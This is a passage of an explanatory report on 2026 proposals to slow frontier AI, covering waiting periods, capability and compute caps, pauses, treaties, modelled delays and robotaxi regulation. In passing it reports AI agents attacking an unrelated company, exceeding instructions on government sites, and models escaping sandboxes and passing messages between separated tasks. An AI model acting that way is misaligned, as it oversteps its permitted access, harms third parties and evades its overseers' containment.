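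The word "pacing" became popular through *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026. It launched with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The employees wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The letter therefore has no trigger, time limit or enforcer.

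Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

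The essay proposes three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

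Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). They would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also says that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and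 that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Apart from the time the tests take, those requirements would slow only a company whose model failed. Amodei's two other rules would restrict speed more directly. One would bar companies from training or deploying models that pass a capability threshold unless safety and security have improved to match.

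The other proposal is a waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve future ones. Suppose a company finishes training a much more capable model on March 1. Under a 60-day wait, it couldn't use that model to improve future models until April 30. Its researchers would keep working with the previous model, so *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a much shorter delay than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The rule is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

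This proposal's weak point is that only a model with "significantly greater capabilities" triggers the wait. A company that improved its model slightly every week might never trigger it unless the regulator added up the small steps. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models a version that applies to every incremental improvement, and calls that assumption generous.

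Anthropic has started a shorter version of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that would make future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the company's other steps:

- It put off pretraining its next models, due to begin in November, until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. The aim is to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment.
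- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

Amodei says no incident prompted the six-week delay and calls it "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is tiny compared with the decades by which forecasts of full automation differ. Amodei also describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it chooses.

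### Limits on how capable AI may become

A waiting period delays more capable AI but doesn't limit how capable it can eventually become. By October, some people in the industry also wanted to cap AI's capabilities. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that this idea was a main topic at The Curve, an annual conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but also that it is "imperative to continue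 building smarter AI".

They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits at all. That is harsh, but hard to rebut while each company can decide for itself that its safeguards are good enough. An outside body with the power to set the threshold and judge the safeguards would answer the criticism.

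OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

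Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he sees three drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which adds much of a model's ability. Companies could easily game the limit, for instance by making a model slightly worse at predicting the particular text in the test. A cap would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

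Because of the first drawback, a cap set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 could have let through the far more capable GPT-5.2.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the gap in models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds at the leading companies, capping perplexity alone would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, especially if a cap left later training as the only way to improve. A perplexity cap would therefore slow progress without stopping it, and would work better alongside the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, which nobody has yet specified.

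### Limits on research compute

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models one at a time, because blocking depends on judging how dangerous each model is. Leicht says such caps are popular because computing power is easy to measure, but he thinks companies could get around them. A company might record an experiment as work for customers, since the same chips can do both.

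A fixed cap would also become less effective as methods improved. If companies learned to do twice as much with the same computing power every year, the government would have to halve the cap every year to slow research by the same amount. This is a concern in 2026. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of computing power accounts for a large part of the recent acceleration, and who therefore prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure.

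Companies can also cut their research compute voluntarily. Leicht mentions Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might move more of its computing power from research to running models for users. The shift would slow Meta's research, but if Meta made it because users bring in more money, it could reverse the decision as soon as research looked more profitable.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI has gone further than its rivals in stopping work already under way. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on August 18 that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The pause covered some reinforcement learning and was due to last two weeks.

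The next pause came in late September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models. It had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

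Training restarted on October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new safeguards. The company moved frontier training into an environment without internet access and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape protected virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

Both pauses addressed particular security failures, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had fixed them. The pauses show that a leading company can stop its most important work at short notice and restart it within weeks. They are much weaker evidence that a company would pause for a year, or that it would pause without an embarrassing incident to prompt it.

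Companies and the government have both delayed deployment. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but it also had to stay within what users had authorised. Earlier in the year, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Such delays needn't slow AI development, because a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research.

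### International agreements

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties that limited nuclear missiles. Scientific American said the proposal had few specifics and quoted a mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company meant it. Others have written much more detailed plans.

The AI Futures Project, the group that built the forecasting model in the last section, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July. In this scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Progress would be slow for much of the decade, though Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would continue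 to develop AI, spreading the work over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

Plan A's slowdown would still transform work very quickly. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs and the economy is roughly doubling every year. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. An economy could hardly double every year without enormous numbers of robots, so the scenario implies that machines also do most manual work by then. Plan A mainly postpones superintelligence, which is a later milestone than full automation of labour. Even with the slowdown, change in the scenario is much faster than someone who expects AGI in about 2050 would predict without one.

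*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a stricter draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The restrictions would have no fixed end date and would last until superintelligence could be developed safely. The drafters accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would be costly for industry and financial markets, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

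The draft treaty has a similar aim to a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, had more than 50,000 signatories. It has no enforcement plan, which the draft treaty tries to supply.

Lifland wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate either Plan A or something like the draft treaty. He would resume development only if China refused, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China would allow. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly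 reduce the risk, domestic rules might be enough.

### Which proposals aim to delay job automation

Plan A comes closest to treating job loss as a reason to slow down. Axios lists mass job loss, loss of control over AI and the concentration of power among the problems that the plan's supporters think a longer timeline would ease. The plan would give governments and workers a few more years to prepare for losing jobs, but it isn't an attempt to preserve them, since only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

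Amodei's September essay also mentions serious economic disruption as a risk, but its waiting period and capability thresholds address the danger that people will lose control of AI or misuse it. The pauses in OpenAI's proposal address the same danger. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth says most signers of the employees' letter want AI to spread through the economy. He says they want better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

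Delaying job automation would be a side effect of all these measures, and a cap on research compute could speed it up at first. Chips that a company can't use for research can run existing models for customers. If that made those models cheaper or easier to get, employers might automate work such as bookkeeping sooner.

The draft treaty would probably delay the automation of desk work the most, since AI would stop getting much better at the tasks it can't yet do. Its effect on manual work is less certain. Robot models are still much smaller than the leading language models, so a limit on the largest training runs might not affect them. Companies could keep teaching robots to fold laundry and make beds even after progress on language models had almost stopped.

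## How much time a slowdown of AI development would add

The waiting periods that Amodei has proposed would probably delay AI that can do all desk work by a few months. Cutting research compute to a tenth would delay it much more, since it could make AI progress about six times slower while the cut lasted. But a delay in AI postpones full automation of labour only if a lack of better AI is holding back robots, factories or employers.

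### Waiting periods

A simple way to estimate the delay from a waiting period is to multiply its length by the number of models it applies to. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, did this for Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. If Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach AI that it could no longer stop, the waits add 6 × 14 = 84 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days per model, which Amodei wants the law to require, would add 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months.

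Häggström meant the 84 days as a generous estimate. It assumes that all progress stops during each wait and that nothing builds up to speed up later work. He also thinks six generations may be far too many. With three, the 14-day waits would add only six weeks. He considers such a delay hopelessly inadequate and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

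Research would continue during a wait because the company would still have its previous model. If researchers using that model work at 80% of the speed they would reach with the new one, a 60-day wait loses 12 days of progress. Six waits lose 72 days, instead of the 360 that would be lost if research stopped. The company may also be allowed to keep training the new model. The proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would allow this, partly because ideas for better methods would pile up during a ban on training.

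Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate how long a slowdown would delay a superhuman AI researcher and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Six complete stops | Superhuman AI researcher | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
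| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

For a 60-day wait, the simulated delay to superintelligence is about a third of the simple estimate. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other.

Delaying a single stage of the work adds even less time. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. He thinks the model's figure is slightly too low.

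A longer wait would slow progress more, especially if newer models speed up research much more than older ones. In one version of their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. Under that assumption, a rule limiting researchers to six-month-old models in November would have slowed progress by about 29% (1.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.71). If the newer models had been no more useful for research than the older ones, the rule would not have slowed progress.

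The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule of this kind with a nine-month lag. It points out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

### How research compute affects time horizons

Limits on computing power work differently because they restrict experiments and training as well as the help that researchers get from AI. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived the rule that if research compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

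Let Y be the time horizon, C the computing power used for training, and E the computing power used for experiments. A stands for the quality of the methods, measured by how far they stretch each unit of training compute. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon depends on methods multiplied by training compute. The second equation describes how methods improve, where λ sets how much additional experiments help and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

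Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can be steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so over time

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Methods get close to this rate within months when computing power is growing as fast as it has been. The last step uses the historical record. Time horizons and computing power both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, which implies that each 1% increase in A × C raises the time horizon by a constant percentage, γ. If training and experiments keep their shares of research compute, then

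growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. These values give a multiplier of 0.89, so time horizons grow almost as fast as research compute.

At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would go from week-long to month-long tasks in 7.5 months. If computing power for research grew half as fast and the rule held, this would take 15 months. The rule treats computing power as the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers as an input, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

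They also tested part of the theory on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were built with the same methods but trained with different amounts of computing power. Under the theory, time horizon should rise with training compute in a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after they corrected for Meta's use of the same training text for every size of model.

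The fit is good across roughly a ten-thousandfold range of computing power. But it covers only two families, the team inferred some of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, each further gain takes more computing power than the last, and a slowdown causes a longer delay. Allowing for the flattening raised one projected delay, for week-long tasks, from two years to seven.

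The main projection uses OpenAI's spending forecast from September 2025, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it arrives seven years later than the earlier trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after the growth in computing power has slowed. For the same reason, a lasting slowdown would delay difficult jobs by more than easy ones.

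The slowdown in this projection comes from slower growth in spending, not from a deliberate choice. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also forecasts a slowdown in growth without government intervention. If so, a cap on computing power would add less time, because some of the growth it ruled out would not have happened even without the cap.

The 2033 date now looks far too late, since even the older, slower trend would bring AI to month-long tasks by early 2028. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more chips. If the model were exactly right, Amodei's waiting period would have no effect, because withholding a better AI researcher wouldn't change the amount of computing power. But METR found that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that progress depends on researchers as well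 as computing power. The model is therefore more useful for showing how slower growth in computing power affects capabilities than for predicting dates.

### A tenfold cut in research compute

The AI Futures Model includes automated researchers. In simulations from 2026, cutting a company's research compute to a tenth makes progress about six times slower than if its staff and computing power stayed constant, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The slowdown would be greater compared with a company that keeps adding chips.

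Immediately after the cut, progress falls to a tenth of its previous pace, because new training adds only a tenth as much to what the models can already do. But the company keeps its existing models and can continue to improve its methods. As it does, it gets more out of the same chips, and the pace partly recovers.

We can calculate where the slowdown settles by comparing the company after the cut with one that kept all its chips, when each reaches the same level of capability. Let N be how many times slower the first company is, and m the factor by which the cut directly reduces its research effort.

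1. In the long run, the pace of progress is proportional to training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company with a tenth of the training compute that is N times slower must therefore have software 10/N times as efficient as the other company's.
2. More efficient software is harder to improve. The growth rate of its efficiency equals research effort divided by efficiency to the power β, so N = m × (10/N)^β.
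3. Solving for N gives

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose the cut reduces research effort to a quarter, so m is 4, and β is 1, which means that software twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. N is then the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If β is 0.5, N is 5.4, and if β is 2, it is 7.4. These inputs are only illustrations, but N lies between m and 10. It is close to m when ideas hardly get harder to find, because only the loss of research effort matters, and close to 10 when they get harder very quickly, because better software can't make up for the missing chips.

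Much of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The forecasters also had to poll AI researchers on how much software progress depends on computing power for experiments. The forecasting model may understate the slowdown because it assumes that a company never has to train a new AI model from scratch. The size of the slowdown also depends on when the cut begins. A cut that began two years before AI had automated coding would make progress only about five times slower.

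A waiting period adds a certain number of weeks for each model, whereas a cut in computing power multiplies all the time remaining. If a milestone is one year away for a company with a fixed stock of chips, a permanent tenfold cut puts it about six years away. If it is five years away, the cut puts it 30 years away. A temporary cut lasting D years delays it by

D × (1 − 1/N)

or about 10 months for a one-year cut and 20 months for a two-year cut, if progress then returns to its old pace.

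Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a smaller cut. From January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, and would move the rest to work such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would add a year before the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself.

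In their example of a company today, such research uses 64% of computing power, so a 15% cap would reduce it by a factor of 4.3. With the same illustrative assumptions as before, the formula gives progress about 3.2 times slower. The cap would add a year to progress that would otherwise take five and a half months, and almost nine years if the same progress would otherwise take four years, provided the cap lasted that long. The proposal's delay is therefore modest largely because its designers believe AI will soon advance very quickly.

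Some research suggests caps would achieve less. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power each took to develop. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow such innovation much. But the improvements that needed significant resources needed twice as much every year, so a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time. Counting improvements also ignores how much each contributes. If Josephson is right that nearly all past gains came from methods that work best at large scale, the improvements still possible under a cap might matter little. A cut in total research compute would also shrink training runs, even if a company needed little compute to find its ideas.

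Several companies already work with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The smaller companies' progress is a poor guide to the effect of an industry-wide cut, because they can train their models on the answers of stronger ones and hire people who know how the leaders work. If every company had a tenth of its current computing power, there would be fewer new ideas to copy.

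Compute caps and deployment lags also slow progress at different times. The AI Futures Project expects a constant cap to add most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, and a nine-month lag to slow the later stages more. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, since a cap works immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

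### Catch-up after a slowdown ends

All these delays could shrink once the limits end, because chips, ideas or money may accumulate during a slowdown and allow faster progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases. In one, companies return to the path they would have followed without the pause, so it causes no lasting delay. In the other, they resume at their old pace and remain behind by the full length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two.

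Suppose companies pause for a year and then progress at 1.5 times their normal pace until they are back on their original schedule. They make up half a year of the delay each year, so catching up takes two years after the pause ends. A milestone originally due 18 months after the start of the pause would arrive six months late, while one due at three years would arrive on time. Catch-up is therefore more likely to cancel the delay for distant milestones, such as full automation of labour, than for the next generation of AI models.

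Chips are the easiest thing to accumulate. With the values Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, training compute accounts for about half of the growth in time horizons (1 ÷ 1.95) and better methods for the other half. A company that bought chips as usual during a year without research could make up roughly half of the lost progress once it had trained a model on all of them. It would still be a year behind on methods, though the extra chips would let it run more experiments.

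Methods can also improve during a pause, if the rules allow it. The AI Futures Project considers a complete pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers, and notes that people could still find ways to run models more cheaply and that companies might generate training data for later use. One explanation for the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, described earlier, is a similar backlog of two years of research and unused computing power. If that explanation is right, a company can apply much of what it learns during a lull to its next model almost at once.

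But AI companies are unlikely to catch up fully, because they also learn by building and selling models. AI Impacts gives the example of a very large training run, which should go better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Each new model also speeds up research, brings in revenue and attracts investors and staff. A company that stops improving its models loses some of those benefits and can't recover them just by using more chips.

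The design of the slowdown also affects catch-up. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unused potential as a stock that later progress draws down. It concludes that investing more in AI early would probably make the eventual burst of progress faster, and that a pause would have a similar effect if it mainly slowed software improvements. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, companies would keep earning money from customers and could keep buying chips, so they would have a lot of spare capacity if the cap ended suddenly. Raising the cap gradually would prevent a sudden jump. Catch-up would not happen while the cap remained in place and companies couldn't evade it.

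### From slower AI to later automation

A two-year delay in AI delays full automation by two years only if the other steps can't start until AI is ready. With the middle durations used earlier, full automation comes in mid-2042 if companies start expanding their robot factories only once AI can do nearly all desk work. If AI takes six years to reach that point instead of four, full automation comes in mid-2044.

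If the factories start expanding now, there are two years of spare time before robots need the AI, so the same delay leaves the date at mid-2038. A four-year delay would move it to mid-2040. In general,

delay to full automation = delay to AI − spare time before robots need it

and the answer is never less than zero.

Slower AI could use up some of the spare time by slowing robotics. If robot designers had weaker AI to help them and robots took four years instead of three to learn manual work, a two-year delay to AI would postpone full automation by one year. But companies such as Figure could keep recording people at work while AI research slowed down, so robots might learn faster once better models arrived.

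Factories might also expand slowly before AI arrives and faster afterwards. Suppose robot production grows 30% a year until AI can help run mines and factories, and then doubles every year. During a two-year delay, production still grows by 69%, which would have taken about nine months at the faster rate. The industry therefore reaches any given output about 15 months late instead of 24. If production were growing 86% a year before AI could help, the industry would be only two or three months late.

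These cases suggest that the milder proposals would hardly change the date of full automation. In Lifland's simulations, a 60- to 90-day waiting period delays AI that can do white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate is very uncertain, and a delay that short might not affect full automation at all. Larsen and Dean's cap might add a year if the factories were ready before the AI. By comparison, if companies don't expand their factories until AI can do desk work, full automation comes four years later, in mid-2042 instead of mid-2038.

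A ten-year delay to desk-work AI would be longer than any of this spare time. In the example where factories expand from now, it would move full automation from mid-2038 to mid-2046. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios reports, but most Americans in that scenario have lost their jobs by the mid-2030s, so it would delay the automation of labour by much less than ten years.

Bookkeeping doesn't need robots, so a delay in AI usually has a more direct effect. If AI becomes cheaper and better than bookkeepers in 2030 and adoption takes nine years, AI does most bookkeeping by 2039. If it reaches that point in 2032 instead, the date is 2041. But firms could use the AI they already have to digitise their records and connect their systems during those two years. If that shortened adoption to eight years, the date would be 2040. If firms couldn't have been ready before 2032 even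 without the slowdown, it would add no delay.

Some versions of pacing would encourage such preparation. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that once automated AI research becomes too risky, companies should have incentives to move computing power and skilled staff to other work, such as safety research, or running existing models for customers and developing new uses for them. Shifting resources to customers and new uses would delay more capable AI while helping employers adopt today's models sooner.

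## How rules on the use of AI and robots lengthen or shorten the wait

Governments, courts and unions can delay automation without slowing AI research, by limiting where machines may work. Driving is the best-documented case. Self-driving cars took about sixteen years to go from their first big public test to a taxi service anyone could use, and nearly all of that time was spent developing the technology. Waiting for permission has since added about a year in San Francisco and up to two and a half years in New York, which still has no such service.

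### Driving

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best one drove a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its cars, which had no steering wheel.

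Waymo took five more years to turn that demonstration into a public service. It began charging passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel, and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. Arizona did little to slow the company, as the governor had told state agencies in 2015 to support testing. The sixteen years from the desert race to the public driverless service are therefore a fair measure of how long the technology took to develop.

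Waymo began carrying its own staff around San Francisco in driverless cars in March 2022, but California did not let it charge for such rides until August 2023. Waymo would have spent some of those 17 months testing anyway. The Chinese cities of Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for driverless rides a year before California let Waymo do so.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

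Waymo has since grown quickly. By June 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 American cities (Popa 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). By October it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and preparing to enter ten other countries, including Japan, Britain and Germany (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). The fleet sizes below are Bloomberg's estimates for September (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

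| Place | Paid driverless rides since | Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | More than 500 |
| San Francisco | 2023 | More than 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 2024 | More than 900 |
| Denver | 2026 | Dozens |
| New York City | Not allowed | None in service |

Driverless taxi service began in Phoenix because Phoenix allowed it early. San Francisco allowed paid rides three years later but has more than twice as many of the cars, apparently because demand there is greater.

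Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If Bloomberg's estimates are right, each car gives at most about 24 rides a day. The cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so opponents who worry about traffic have a reasonable complaint.

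Waymo plans to go from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027, which means doubling its fleet every six months (DiMauro (2026), *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. That looks optimistic, because the fleet would have to double in about ten weeks. If each car gives 24 rides a day, 20,000 cars could give about 480,000.

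### Cities that say no

New York is the largest ride-hailing market in the United States. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxi pilots in the state outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later. Popa attributes Waymo's absence from the city to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the taxi lobby and labour unions, and concludes that the obstacle is political rather than technical.

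Rules, rather than technology, are probably what keeps robotaxis out of New York now, but that may not have been true for long. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. If the same cars could have handled Manhattan, the rules have delayed robotaxis in New York by two and a half years. But New York gets snow, and Waymo only began public service in a city with regular heavy snow, Denver, in September 2026. Counting from then, the delay is three months. Any further years of delay will be easier to attribute to politics.

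Waymo is trying to change the politics through a group it backs, which includes several former New York officials and began campaigning on traffic safety in September (Jefferson 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying the state in the first half of the year (Jefferson 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Most of that apparently had little to do with robotaxis, since an Uber-backed group campaigning on car insurance reported spending $12.7 million.

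A city can also allow driverless cars but require a person in them. Minneapolis considered requiring human "safety monitors" paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg (2026), *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). At $16 an hour, monitors for a car that runs 20 hours a day would cost about $117,000 a year, which would cancel most of the saving from removing the driver. The council passed the rule, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and an attempt to override the veto failed in October on a 7–5 vote (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters intend to try again (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026)).

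More disputes of this kind are likely as the service spreads. San Diego's council asked for stronger safeguards within two weeks of Waymo's public launch there, after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October and warned legislators of harm to jobs as well as to safety (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

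Local bans hinder driverless freight more than driverless taxis, because one lorry trip can cross several states. When Aurora began driverless lorry runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, California still barred driverless vehicles of that weight, so a lorry going from Texas to Los Angeles would have needed a driver for the last part of the trip. Other rules get in the way unintentionally because they assume that every vehicle has a driver. US federal law requires the driver of a broken-down lorry to put warning devices on the road within ten minutes, which is impossible if nobody is on board.

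### Ports, safety standards and licences

Rotterdam has moved containers with driverless vehicles since 1993. On the American East and Gulf coasts, the master contract between port employers and the dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association, bans fully automated terminals and any equipment that works without human interaction. Employers can introduce other new technology only after agreeing on staffing levels with the union. The contract followed a three-day strike in October 2024 and runs until September 30, 2030.

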